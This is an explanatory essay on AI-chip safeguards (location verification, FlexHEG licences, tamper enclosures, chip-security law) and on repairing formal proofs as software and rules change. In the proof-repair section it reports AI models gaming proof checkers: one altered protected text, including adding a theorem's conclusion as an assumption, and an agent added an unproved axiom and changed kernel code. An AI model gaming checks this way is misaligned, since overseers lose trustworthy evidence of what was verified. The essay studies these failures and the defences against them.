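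Location checks use the speed of light. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the authenticated reply. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Detours and slow equipment only add delay, which can make a chip look farther away than it is but never nearer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* calls this the most promising approach, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says good worldwide accuracy would take fewer than 500 landmarks. However, the timing no longer shows where the chip is if somebody has extracted its key, because another computer can then answer from the permitted country.

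Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, combine several of these safeguards. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that can enforce rules on the chip's behaviour. For example, it could count the operations in a training run and stop the chip at an agreed limit. The owner could then prove compliance without showing anyone the model.

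In a study commissioned by the British agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne propose that the rules should change only when enough parties from a named group sign the update. An operator could decline to install a stricter rule, so they also suggest requiring chips to have a periodic licence that names the oldest acceptable version. With three-month licences, an operator could ignore a new rule for at most three months.

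| Safeguard | What it needs from outside | If that stops |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Signed firmware updates from the maker | The chip runs on, with every flaw that people have found since |
| Attestation | The maker's current list of valid keys | Verifiers reject new chips, or accept withdrawn keys |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Inspectors | Nobody sees the broken seal |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | A charged battery whenever the mains is off | It erases its keys or stops sensing, depending on the design |
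| Location check | Landmark servers, and somebody to follow up a missing reply | The chip could be anywhere |
| FlexHEG with licences | New licences, signed rule changes and a sound enclosure | The chip stops when its licence runs out |

Of the six safeguards, only the licence reliably fails closed, and only while the chip's clock works and nobody has got past the enclosure.

### Batteries, sensors and seals

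Sensors in a tamper-responding enclosure need a battery to keep working when the server is unplugged, which a thief would do first. A one amp-hour battery would run sensors that draw 10 microamps for 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. If faster sensing takes 50 microamps, the battery would last a little over two years. A server that stays plugged in hardly uses its battery, but the battery still ages, and heat speeds this up. Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. By the rough rule that chemical reactions double in speed with every 10°C rise, a battery that lasts ten years at 25°C would last two and a half at 45°C.

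Replacing a battery inside the enclosure means opening the enclosure, which the sensors are designed to detect. A technician can change a battery outside it in minutes, but a thief can reach it too. A cautious designer would make the device fail closed by erasing its keys when the voltage runs low. After three years in a warehouse, the grid company's spare server might then have no keys as well as no valid certificates.

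Sensors drift as well. One common type measures the electrical resistance of a fine conducting mesh around the enclosure and raises an alarm if the resistance changes. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree, so an alarm set to trip at a 5% change would go off after 13 degrees of warming unless the circuit corrected for temperature. Corrosion and repeated heating add slower changes. If these add half a percentage point a year, and ordinary noise takes up two of the five percentage points, the mesh would give a false alarm after about six years. The device could avoid this by slowly updating its baseline resistance, but a patient attacker might then make changes slowly enough to look like ageing.

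Seals need no battery, and inspectors don't have to look at every one. If an operator has opened 5% of the enclosures at a site, and inspectors examine 60 chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

This is true whether the site has ten thousand chips or a million, as long as broken seals always show. If people learn to reseal half of the enclosures without leaving a trace, the chance of detection drops to 78%, and inspectors must examine about 120 to get back to 95%. This decline is realistic because Petrie and Aarne mention reports that some Cold War seals can be defeated. More inspection can make up for a weaker seal unless people can reseal every enclosure without leaving a trace.

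### Ageing transistors and the fingerprints that depend on them

Transistors also wear. While one is switched on, charge gradually gets trapped in and around the thin insulating layer at its gate, and it then needs a slightly higher voltage to switch. In a widely used model, the shift grows with the sixth root of time:

$$\Delta V \propto t^{1/6}$$

The shift grows with the sixth root of time, so half of the shift that a chip will show after ten years happens in the first eight weeks or so (ten years divided by 2⁶ is 57 days). Heat and high voltage increase the shift. Designers run chips a little slower than they could go when new, and this margin usually keeps ageing from affecting ordinary programs for years.

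A chip's fingerprint, which engineers call a physically unclonable function (PUF), has less margin for ageing because it depends on tiny differences between transistors. When a common type of memory cell powers up, it settles at 0 or 1 depending on which of its two halves is slightly stronger. The pattern across thousands of cells differs from chip to chip, and the chip can derive a secret key from it at each start instead of storing a key that a thief could copy. But some cells are so nearly balanced that their value changes from one start to the next, and ageing increases their number. When a cell keeps holding its usual start-up value, the stronger half wears and the two halves move closer to balance. Engineers therefore sometimes store the opposite value to reinforce the pattern.

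Error correction can compensate for much of this wear. Suppose the chip uses fifteen cells for each bit of a 128-bit key and takes a majority vote. If each cell has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chip fails to rebuild its key about once in 43,000 starts. At 10%, it fails about once in 230. A modest increase in wear can thus make a reliable key fail often enough to be a nuisance, and the designer has to decide in advance how many spare cells the chip will need in its last year of service.

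The same method can protect an enclosure without a battery if the key comes from the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure's wall. Cutting the mesh changes those properties and destroys the key. Petrie and Aarne warn that producing such a key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so the enclosure might still need powered sensors. If the mesh ages beyond what the error correction can handle, the chip loses its key, as it would after a break-in.

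### When a false alarm destroys the chip

Fuses or other parts that disable a chip after tampering stop a thief from using it. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an attacker could trigger these parts on purpose to disable equipment, but add that the parts generally make physical attacks less rewarding. They want each device to have a precise contract specifying when it should warn the network and when it should delete its secrets.

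The cost of a false alarm depends on what the device destroys. If it only erases its keys, the maker can examine the chip and issue new keys. If it blows thousands of microscopic fuses, an option in the FlexHEG design, somebody has to buy another chip. Suppose 100,000 chips each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in a year. The owners would lose about 600 chips over six years even if nobody attacked them. Adding sensors makes an attack harder to hide, but if any one of ten can trigger destruction, the false alarms of all ten add up. Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent most false alarms but would also let through an attack that only one could detect.

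The denial-of-service objection is much weaker for attackers who can reach the enclosure, since they could usually smash the chip with a hammer anyway. Triggering the tamper response remotely or on many chips at once is more serious. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* addresses remote triggering by keeping the tamper circuit separate from the guarantee processor, so that no network message can set it off. Mass triggering is harder to rule out, because Petrie and Aarne include temperature and its rate of change among the things that sensors might measure. If the chips in the Dutch data centre that heated up to 44°C had carried tamper sensors with overly tight thresholds, a brief voltage dip could have led to a hall full of chips being permanently disabled.

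Repairs are also a problem if a single enclosure surrounds a whole rack. This is quicker to design than an enclosure for each chip, but nobody should open it once it is sealed. If each of 72 chips has a 3% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails in the first year is 89%, and after six years about 12 will have failed. The owner can install spares at the start, as makers of solid-state drives do with memory. Petrie and Aarne think this is easier in racks where every chip connects to a central hub than in grids where each chip passes data to its neighbours.

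### Protections that nobody can fully patch

A chip's protection can weaken even if its battery is fresh and its transistors have not worn, because people learn more about it. A firmware update can correct firmware, but it cannot change the wiring, the enclosure or the first instructions the chip runs at startup, which are usually built into the silicon. Petrie and Aarne describe hardware security as a field where attackers have more of an advantage than in cryptography, and where makers often rely on keeping their designs secret. Protection that relies on secrecy weakens as the design becomes better known.

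Let F be the cost of working out an attack and c the cost of carrying it out on each chip. Defeating N chips then costs

$$F + cN$$

If developing an attack costs $10 million (F), unlocking each chip costs another $5,000 (c), and each unlocked chip is worth $30,000 to a thief, the attack is profitable only for someone with more than 400 chips. Once the method is public, F falls to nearly zero and the attack is profitable even for someone with one chip. A good design therefore keeps c high by making each chip require fresh work with expensive tools. Designs that rely on a chip being useless without secret firmware do this badly because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, an attacker needs to get that firmware only once, perhaps from a single disloyal employee.

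In 2025, academic researchers defeated the trusted execution environments of leading chip makers, including Intel and AMD. These environments are protected areas of a processor that can attest to the software they run. The makers replied that attacks requiring physical access to the machine were outside their threat models, the sets of attacks their products are designed to resist. That exclusion is reasonable for a company renting out servers in its own guarded building, but much less so for a smuggled chip or an arms-control agreement, because the suspected party then owns the building where the chips are kept.

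Stronger enclosures exist. The American standard FIPS 140 grades the physical defences of cryptographic hardware, and Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with its top grade. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although someone has broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne expect that national intelligence agencies can probably defeat the best enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. A FIPS 140 certificate normally lasts five years, after which the maker has to seek validation again.

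FlexHEG can deliberately include an unpatchable part. Owners may fear that the other parties will later vote to cripple their chips, so the design can include a minimum set of rules, with reduced performance, that no update can remove. If someone then finds a security flaw in those rules, nobody can fix it without the owners' cooperation.

### A flaw found in year three

These figures are invented. A maker sells 20,000 protected chips at the start of one year, 30,000 a year later and 50,000 a year after that. Each chip lasts six years. At the end of the third year, researchers find a flaw in how the chips check firmware signatures.

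In the newest 50,000 chips, the faulty step is in firmware, which the maker can update. In the others, it is in silicon. Suppose the update works on nine chips in ten, and 60% of the chips it can't fix are in buildings that inspectors can enter. Inspectors can restrict those chips to approved work by controlling the room and its network cables. The other 40% are safe only if their owners replace them.

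| Where the flaw lies | Fixed by firmware | Restricted | Only replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware, in all chips | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| Silicon in the older half, firmware in the rest | 45% | 33% | 22% |
| Silicon, in all chips | 0% | 60% | 40% |

A chip that accepts forged firmware can be made to ignore its licence, so restrictions on its use have to come from people and locked doors.

In the mixed case, 22,000 chips need replacing. If their owners keep them until they wear out, the chips will run unprotected for a total of 82,000 chip-years. If a corrected design takes two years to arrive and the owners then swap every chip at once, the total is still 44,000 chip-years, more than half the first figure. Switching the chips off on the day of the discovery would reduce the total to zero, but the owners would lose two years of computing.

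A correction in silicon may take more than two years, because it has to go through much the same steps as the first rollout of a security feature. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding such a feature to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. Using an estimate from the research group Epoch AI, they allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace the old ones from frontier AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, or longer if the growth in computing power slows.

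### Chip-security law in late 2026

American lawmakers have focused on where chips are, mainly to stop smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), but they were not yet law on 4 December.

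The Chip Security Act might not change any chip, because the options in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) include periodic on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and timed signals to a landmark server. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads the March 2026 committee version as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department, which would have a year to impose it. Rehman objects that owners could hide evidence before a predictable audit, and wants random or very short-notice visits. The committee version also calls for techniques that are feasible on the date the Act becomes law. Read literally, this would limit the standard to what was feasible on that date, which is awkward for a safeguard that weakens with age.

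The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They did not put this in writing. Advocates at the Foundation for American Innovation argue in *The Chip Security Act* that a standard firmware update could add location checks even to Nvidia chips already abroad.

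Some tracking is already in use. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips will have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location of chips for government audits. It covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites in person. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free and that one reseller with customers in Malaysia said it would gladly adopt it if that helped win export approval.

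Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the tool. It also cites a Georgetown University research centre's estimate that timed signals are accurate to about 20 miles at best; the Foundation for American Innovation gives a median of about 60 miles. Either figure is accurate enough to distinguish most countries, but not neighbouring data centres. Nvidia's attestation for the tool works only on its two newest chip families, so it will not cover older chips during their remaining working lives, even though a separate team has demonstrated timed location checks on the older H100.

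None of this would limit what an AI does. A location check can't show who is using a chip remotely or what it is computing. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, stresses that it rules out any reading that would require a kill switch or a geofence. That makes the bill easier to pass and protects owners from losing equipment to false alarms. It also leaves FlexHEG, which would control how chips are used, without a legal mandate.

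### Protection for the length of an agreement

Proponents can reply that a safeguard only has to last as long as the agreement it supports. Two governments that agree to limit AI training for four years need chips that stay trustworthy for four years, and can then negotiate again with better hardware. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends short guarantees about an AI's behaviour on similar grounds. Petrie and Aarne would start with software that uses existing trusted execution environments, backed by seals, extra sensors and intelligence agencies looking for cheating, while engineers develop stronger enclosures.

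This reply is strong for frontier training. If new chips make old ones uncompetitive within about four years, a flaw in an old generation matters less each year, provided that the new generation has a sound safeguard. Suppose the chance of someone finding a practical attack is 10% a year. A safeguard then has a 66% chance of surviving a four-year agreement, and inspections can cover part of the remaining risk. Over the twelve years that a chip might serve in the grid company's gatekeeper, the chance of survival falls to 28%. The gatekeeper doesn't need a frontier chip, so competition won't force the company to replace the old one, and the company has to plan the replacement itself.

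The agreement also has to cover chips that outlive it. A chip with a six-year life, bought in the last year of a four-year agreement, would run for about five years after the agreement ended. If the chip needs a new licence every three months, somebody has to keep issuing licences, or the owners will lose working hardware when the talks break down. If it doesn't need a licence, it can keep running without limits once the agreement ends.

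## Repairing proofs when software, world model or rules change

Even if the grid company's chips stay sound, engineers will fix faults in the gatekeeper's program, new power plants will connect to the network, and legislators will pass new safety rules. After any of these changes, the company's proof may still be valid, but only for the old system.

### One proof for one version

The grid's guarantee is a theorem about a particular program, world model and specification, and a proof checker treats each of them as an exact text. If somebody edits one, the old proof still holds for the old text, but the company has to run the checker again to find out whether it holds for the new text, and it may not.

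Standing proofs may need repair when the software, world model or rules change. Examples are the proof that the gatekeeper's program releases only safe commands and the proof that the backup controller can recover from every state in a given range. A new version of the program can break the gatekeeper proof. A higher peak load in the world model can break the recovery proof, because the controller may lack the spare generation to cope with it. A stricter specification can break both. *Event-B Agent* (2026), a design for AI that builds and repairs formal models, re-runs every proof after each change to the model, so that nobody relies on a broken one. Proofs of individual commands need no repair, because the AI writes each one against the current model and nobody uses it again.

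Until somebody repairs a broken proof, the company can keep the old version with whatever fault the update was meant to correct, run the new version without a guarantee, or hand the grid to the backup controller. It won't want to rely on the backup controller for months.

### A one-line change to the gatekeeper

Part of the gatekeeper's program protects the power line with the 1,200-megawatt limit. The program releases a command only if h + a ≤ 1,200, where h is the highest load, in megawatts, that the world model allows on the line and a is the load that the command would add.

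A lemma, which is a small theorem used in proving larger ones, connects this test to the line itself. It states that if the program releases a command, and the actual load x is no higher than h, the line will carry at most 1,200 megawatts. The proof is short:

$$x + a \;\le\; h + a \;\le\; 1200$$

The left-hand inequality holds because x is at most h, and the right-hand one is the program's own test.

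Now suppose the company installs equipment that handles only whole megawatts, and a programmer changes the test to round(h) + round(a) ≤ 1,200. The checker rejects the proof because the program no longer tests whether h + a ≤ 1,200. The lemma itself has become false. If h is 1,100.4 and a is 99.8, they round to 1,100 and 100, so the program releases the command even though the line could carry 1,200.2 megawatts.

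The repair has to change the program as well as the proof. Rounding moves a number by at most half a megawatt, so two rounded numbers can understate the total by at most one. The programmer lowers the limit in the test to 1,199, and the proof becomes

$$x + a \;\le\; h + a \;\le\; \text{round}(h) + \text{round}(a) + 1 \;\le\; 1199 + 1 = 1200$$

The lemma's statement is the same as before, so every larger proof that uses it still works. However, the repair causes a few more needless refusals, for example of a command that would bring the load to exactly 1,200.

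An update can also break a proof while the lemma stays true. Suppose the programmer keeps the original test but moves the sum h + a into a separate function called "worst". The program behaves as before. But the recorded proof is a list of instructions for the checker to replace the name of the test with its definition and then do the arithmetic. That definition now contains the name "worst" where the sum used to be, so the arithmetic step fails. To repair the proof, somebody adds "worst" to the names the checker should replace.

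Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring*, measured how often such harmless edits break proofs. They made 458 altered versions of small programs, used the proof checker Lean to confirm that each behaved exactly like its original, and re-ran the existing proofs unchanged. When the edit moved code into a new function, human-written proofs survived only 4.3% of the time, and proofs by three specialised AI models 13% to 27%. Most of the failures were easy to repair, since changing a single name fixed 109 of the 139 failed proofs on which Mandiga and Li tried it.

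In both grid examples, the programmer sees a proof that no longer passes. Somebody still has to find out whether the update was harmless or would have overloaded a line.

### What seL4 cost to prove and to change

The best-known record of proof maintenance comes from seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Its developers wrote the main proof by hand and had a computer check every step. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages. Design, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) puts the proof of correctness alone at about 20.

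To prove that the kernel does not leak information between programs it should keep apart, Klein and colleagues later rewrote the specification so that it left no choices open. They report that rewriting it and repairing the existing proofs took about 18.5 person-months, or 8% of the original effort, while the new proofs took 20.4 person-months. Nearly half the work of adding this property therefore went into revising the existing specification and proofs.

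A developer on the seL4 mailing list writes that the team has updated the proofs continually since 2009, mostly to add features, simplify the interface or make the kernel faster. The team does not change the verified code to fix bugs, a common reason for changing other software, so verification removes some upkeep as well as adding some. The developer calls predicting the cost of a new proof "a bit of a black art", and says that outsiders who want a verified feature need to bring funding.

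### Bugs in what the proofs took as given

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connected each verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. One server, for example, relied on a single call to the operating system to return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived. Another relied on the network never delivering a message twice, so a duplicate could overwrite new data with old.

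Of the other five bugs, three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. Two of the tool bugs could make the tools pass incorrect programs. All sixteen bugs were in the trusted base, the parts that the proofs assumed were correct. Fonseca and colleagues found none in the verified protocols, although they spent more than eight months looking. The systems were research prototypes and the sample was small, but the result is good evidence that proofs work and that the assumptions behind them need testing.

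This evidence, like the record of the effort seL4 took, comes from earlier proofs that people wrote. The proofs of the three server systems also stopped well above the hardware. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes the use of AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. Its theorem covers the exact bytes of the compiled kernel running on a detailed model of a processor, so it does not assume that the compiler is correct.

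| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | About 20 person-years | 102 days, for two researchers with AI agents |
| A later change | 18.5 person-months to revise the specification and repair the proofs | Several hours to repair the proofs after a change to the code |

Even if both researchers worked every day, 102 days comes to less than seven person-months. The two projects proved different things, though. For instance, the xv6 theorem does not cover leaks between programs. Revising a specification is also a bigger change than revising a line of code.

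The work on xv6 also uncovered eleven bugs, including a false assumption about the hardware. Its developers had tested xv6 only on an emulator, a program that imitates a processor. By default, the emulator turned on a memory feature that the processor's specification leaves off, and the kernel depended on that feature. No test on that emulator could have revealed the mistake, but the proof could not be completed until someone corrected it.

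The assumptions have moved down into the processor model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in that model too, and tested the model against an emulator, a physical circuit board and a simulated chip.

### AI that writes and repairs proofs

Any edit to xv6's source code can shift addresses throughout the compiled kernel, which breaks proofs about parts nobody meant to change. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human engineers would want to redo the proofs after every edit, but an AI agent did so each time within several hours. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a similar system that corrects faults in a verified compiler and updates its correctness proofs in the same step.

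Small models can do part of this work. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one that a company can run on its own computers. The model proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result, which used GPT-4 on a different selection of 340 theorems, was 27.06%.

A model can also get a proof accepted by changing what it proves. Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *CAPRI*, gave a model twelve broken proofs, three times under each of five procedures. It properly repaired the proof in 138 of the 180 runs. One of the best procedures allowed up to four attempts, with the checker's error messages after each failure, and repaired 32 out of 36. But the checker also accepted six results in which the model had altered text it had no permission to change. In one, it had added the theorem's conclusion as an assumption,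 which made the proof trivial. No such result occurred when the model could edit only the proof itself, and it still repaired 29 out of 36.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich saw something similar. One agent missed a bug in the kernel, and to get around the difficulty it altered the kernel's code and added an unproved axiom. The grid company can guard against such shortcuts fairly easily, because an ordinary program can compare the theorem and its list of axioms before and after each repair.

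The most striking evidence that formal proofs have become easier to produce comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof had about 17 million lines, written for the Lean checker, 85 times as many as the seL4 proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that five days later a team at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. The theorems were word for word the same, and six checking programs accepted the new proof.

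That is proof maintenance on a huge scale. In less than a week, a few people and an AI replaced an entire proof with one less than a two-hundredth as long, without changing its theorems. Lines in different proof languages are not strictly comparable, and counting days of human work leaves out the cost of computing. Even so, a company that can pay for such tools no longer has to expect every update to its gatekeeper to require months of work.

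One part of the work on the Riemann hypothesis still depended on people, who had to check that the formal statement was the right one. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists this first among four criteria for accepting the proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement, and they won't have to do so again, because the meaning of the hypothesis won't change. The grid company's theorem is about a region's demand for electricity and a country's idea of safety, so people will have to vet its statement again when either one changes.

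### When the grid drifts away from its model

A world model can become wrong even if nobody edits it. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car validated for certain visibility and road conditions. On the road, the car has to keep checking that those conditions still hold and, if they don't, work out what that means for safety.

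For the grid's runtime monitor, the simplest check is whether each reading falls inside the range that the model predicts. To catch slow changes before they reach the edge of the range, the monitor can also average the errors over many days. Suppose the forecast of the evening peak is typically wrong by about 30 megawatts, as often too high as too low, and new electric cars then raise the true peak by 10 megawatts. Nobody could see that in one evening's reading. But if the errors on different evenings are independent, the average over n evenings typically varies by only

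$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ megawatts}$$

After 81 evenings the usual variation is 3.3 megawatts, so a shift of 10 megawatts is three times as large and hard to put down to chance. A sudden jump of 90 megawatts would stand out as clearly on the first evening, while a shift of 5 megawatts would take 324 evenings. The ranges in the model therefore need enough slack to cover whatever drift can build up before the monitor detects it.

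The monitor can check the model only in conditions that occur. The proof also has to cover the coldest night in twenty years, and errors in that part of the model stay hidden until the night arrives. Nor can the monitor check the model's predictions for commands that the AI has never given. Zou, citing Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect, points out that predicting what is likely to happen differs from working out what would happen if somebody deliberately changed the conditions. Years of accurate forecasts with a line in service are little evidence of what would happen if the AI switched it off, yet the gatekeeper may have to judge that command tomorrow.

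Zou also warns that monitors, simulations and safety cases, the documents that argue a system is safe enough, may each rest on different assumptions. Suppose the proof assumes that the load on the 1,200-megawatt line never exceeds 1,100, but engineers set the monitor to react only above 1,150 to reduce false alarms. One evening the load reaches 1,130, and the monitor raises no alarm. The gatekeeper releases a command that adds 80 megawatts, because the worst case under the proof's assumption is 1,180. The line then carries 1,210. Both components worked as designed, and the company could have prevented the overload by generating the monitor's threshold from the same file as the proof.

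After an alarm, someone has to decide how to correct the model. Widening the range to include the new readings always stops the alarm, but it also makes the gatekeeper refuse more commands, and the new range may be wrong by spring. If the cause is a half-built housing estate, the load will keep rising. If it is a broken meter, the meter needs replacing and the model doesn't need to change. AI can suggest likely causes and repair the proofs once the model has changed, but finding out what is being built, and where, requires contact with the builders.

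### When the rules no longer say what people mean

The monitor cannot detect an outdated specification, because every measurement can match the model while the grid does something the law now forbids.

Suppose legislators decide that hospitals should be the last to lose power in a shortage. The company asks an AI to add this to the specification, and the AI writes that no other customer may have power while any hospital is without it. By lunchtime the AI has repaired all the proofs. Then a storm cuts the only line to a village clinic that is registered as a hospital. The backup controller would have to cut power to three million people to satisfy the rule as written.

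A better rule would forbid the controller from disconnecting a hospital when it could disconnect someone else. That still leaves open whether a hospital with full diesel tanks should keep its power ahead of a care home with none, and what to do about patients who depend on medical equipment at home. A prover can show what follows from each version of the rule, but not which version the legislators would choose, and they may not have thought about it.

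A specification can also be so weak that it protects nobody. For example, an empty priority list satisfies a rule that every hospital on the list keeps its power. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a similar problem with a theorem that xv6's files survive a crash. The theorem assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every reboot, so it proved nothing about crashes. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but they had not read it in full and learned of the problem only when they asked whether all the unfinished projects were complete.

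Current AI is much better at meeting a specification than at writing one. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested agents on real software faults, using specifications built from corrections known to work. The agents fixed considerably more faults when given a correct specification, but gained nothing from writing their own, because theirs left out part of the required behaviour. Better models may close this gap for software. Writing a specification for a new law is harder, because there is no known correct answer to compare it with.

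The British programme behind *Safeguarded AI* funds work on this problem. Ammann wants tools that help people put their goals into words and that search a draft specification for hidden assumptions and surprising cases. With such a tool, the company might have learned about the village clinic before the storm. People in the care home may disagree with people in the hospital about the rule even when both groups understand it perfectly, so Ammann is also interested in bargaining methods for combining their preferences.

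People can need to read much less than the full proof. Stating what xv6 will print on its screen takes about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 for the standard processor model, out of 1.6 million lines in the whole project. But reading still limits how fast a company can safely change its rules. Suppose an update used to take the grid company twenty working days, eighteen for the proofs and two for deciding what the new rule should mean. AI that repairs the proofs overnight would cut this to a little over two days. An even faster prover would save only a few more hours, and a company used to overnight proofs may be tempted to skip the two days spent deciding what the rule should mean.

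## Supply of parts, and knowing that the machine is the one that was verified

AI can repair a proof overnight, but if a chip in the gatekeeper's server fails, the grid company has to find someone who still makes that chip, then check that the one that arrives matches the one described in the proof. These problems are connected, because a company that can't get the right part is tempted to fit a substitute.

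### Machines that outlive their parts

A part is obsolete when nobody makes it any more, even if the machine around it works well. The B-52 bomber entered service in 1955, and the US Air Force expected it to last 20 years. The last one arrived in 1962, and the Air Force now plans to fly the remaining 76 through the 2050s, according to *B-52 Bomber* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Some of the original manufacturers may no longer exist, and finding a replacement part has sometimes taken years. The fleet missed its readiness target in seven of the eleven years from 2011 to 2021, partly because of obsolete parts.

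The office that manages the B-52 had no complete list of the aircraft's spare parts, which number about 74,000, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of B-52 Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages* (2023). Without a complete list, it is hard to tell which parts are about to lose their last manufacturer.

Replacing obsolete equipment takes a long time too. The Air Force is already short of parts for the present engines and plans to install new ones, but the schedule for the new engines has slipped by more than 15 months since 2023. GAO warns that the maintenance plans are still based on the new engines arriving on time.

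The B-52 still flies despite obsolete parts, but its current upgrades will cost about $21 billion, or more than $270 million per aircraft. Few power companies could spend on that scale, though their nuclear plants also contain obsolete equipment. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, estimates that on average about 20% of the equipment that staff can identify in a nuclear plant is obsolete, which can mean nearly 10,000 items in a single American plant.

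When a maker announces that it will stop producing a part, the owner can buy enough spares to last. Suppose each of the grid company's 5,000 plants and substations has a module that checks signatures, 2% of the modules fail each year, and the company wants to keep using this type of module for another fifteen years. It should expect 1,500 failures. If the failures are independent, the total will typically differ from this by only about 39, so 1,600 spares would almost certainly be enough. But if the true failure rate is 3%, the company will need about 2,250. An error in the estimated rate therefore matters far more than chance variation, and the company has to estimate the rate before it can see how the oldest modules age.

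The alternative is a different chip, which may not fit the proof. The company can prepare for this by proving its theorem about a published instruction set, which lists the commands a processor must carry out and what each one does. It can then use any chip that follows the instruction set, whoever makes it. Someone still has to check that each new chip follows it, including details that software relies on without anyone noticing, such as the memory setting that surprised xv6's developers.

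### The memory shortage of 2026

Parts can also become scarce while factories are still making them. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a forecast by the market researcher IDC. Supply agreements and firm orders for AI now take about half of the available capacity for DRAM (working memory) and NAND (storage). IDC expects about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025, and no relief until the second half of 2028.

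The growth of AI is therefore using up parts that a boundary around an AI also needs. New memory capacity will probably go to AI and servers first, so the gatekeeper's server may get its memory early, while meters and relay stations, which use cheaper components, may get theirs later.

A high price is unlikely to stop a company from buying the hundred modules it needs each year. Delay is a bigger danger. If modules arrive two months after the company orders them, it needs about 17 in stock to replace those that fail in the meantime. If they take a year, it needs about 100. A company that learns of the delay only when it places an order may run out.

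Advanced chipmaking is also concentrated in very few places. Three companies make most of the world's DRAM, and TSMC makes most leading-edge processors, largely in Taiwan. Nvidia and AMD sell competing chips, but both rely on TSMC to manufacture them, so buying from both gives little protection against an earthquake or a blockade. The gatekeeper is easier to supply than the AI because it is a small program that can run on an older type of processor, which many factories know how to make. However, manufacturers are also most likely to discontinue older types.

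### Is this the machine in the proof?

Dickson asks how anybody can know that a machine is the one in the proof, and the same question applies to a replacement when it arrives. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of a DNA synthesiser that comes with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. An inspector would have to check that every wire and transistor matches the design and that nobody has added a secret way in. The inspector might have to take the machine apart down to its smallest pieces, and anyone with that much access could also tamper with it. Dickson thinks that a customer using a chatbot over the internet has no way to check at all.

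Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes tying the proof to the machine with cryptography, supported by secure hardware such as FlexHEG. In the grid company's case, the proof certificate would contain a fingerprint of the verified program, and a regulator would compare that fingerprint with the one in the server's attestation.

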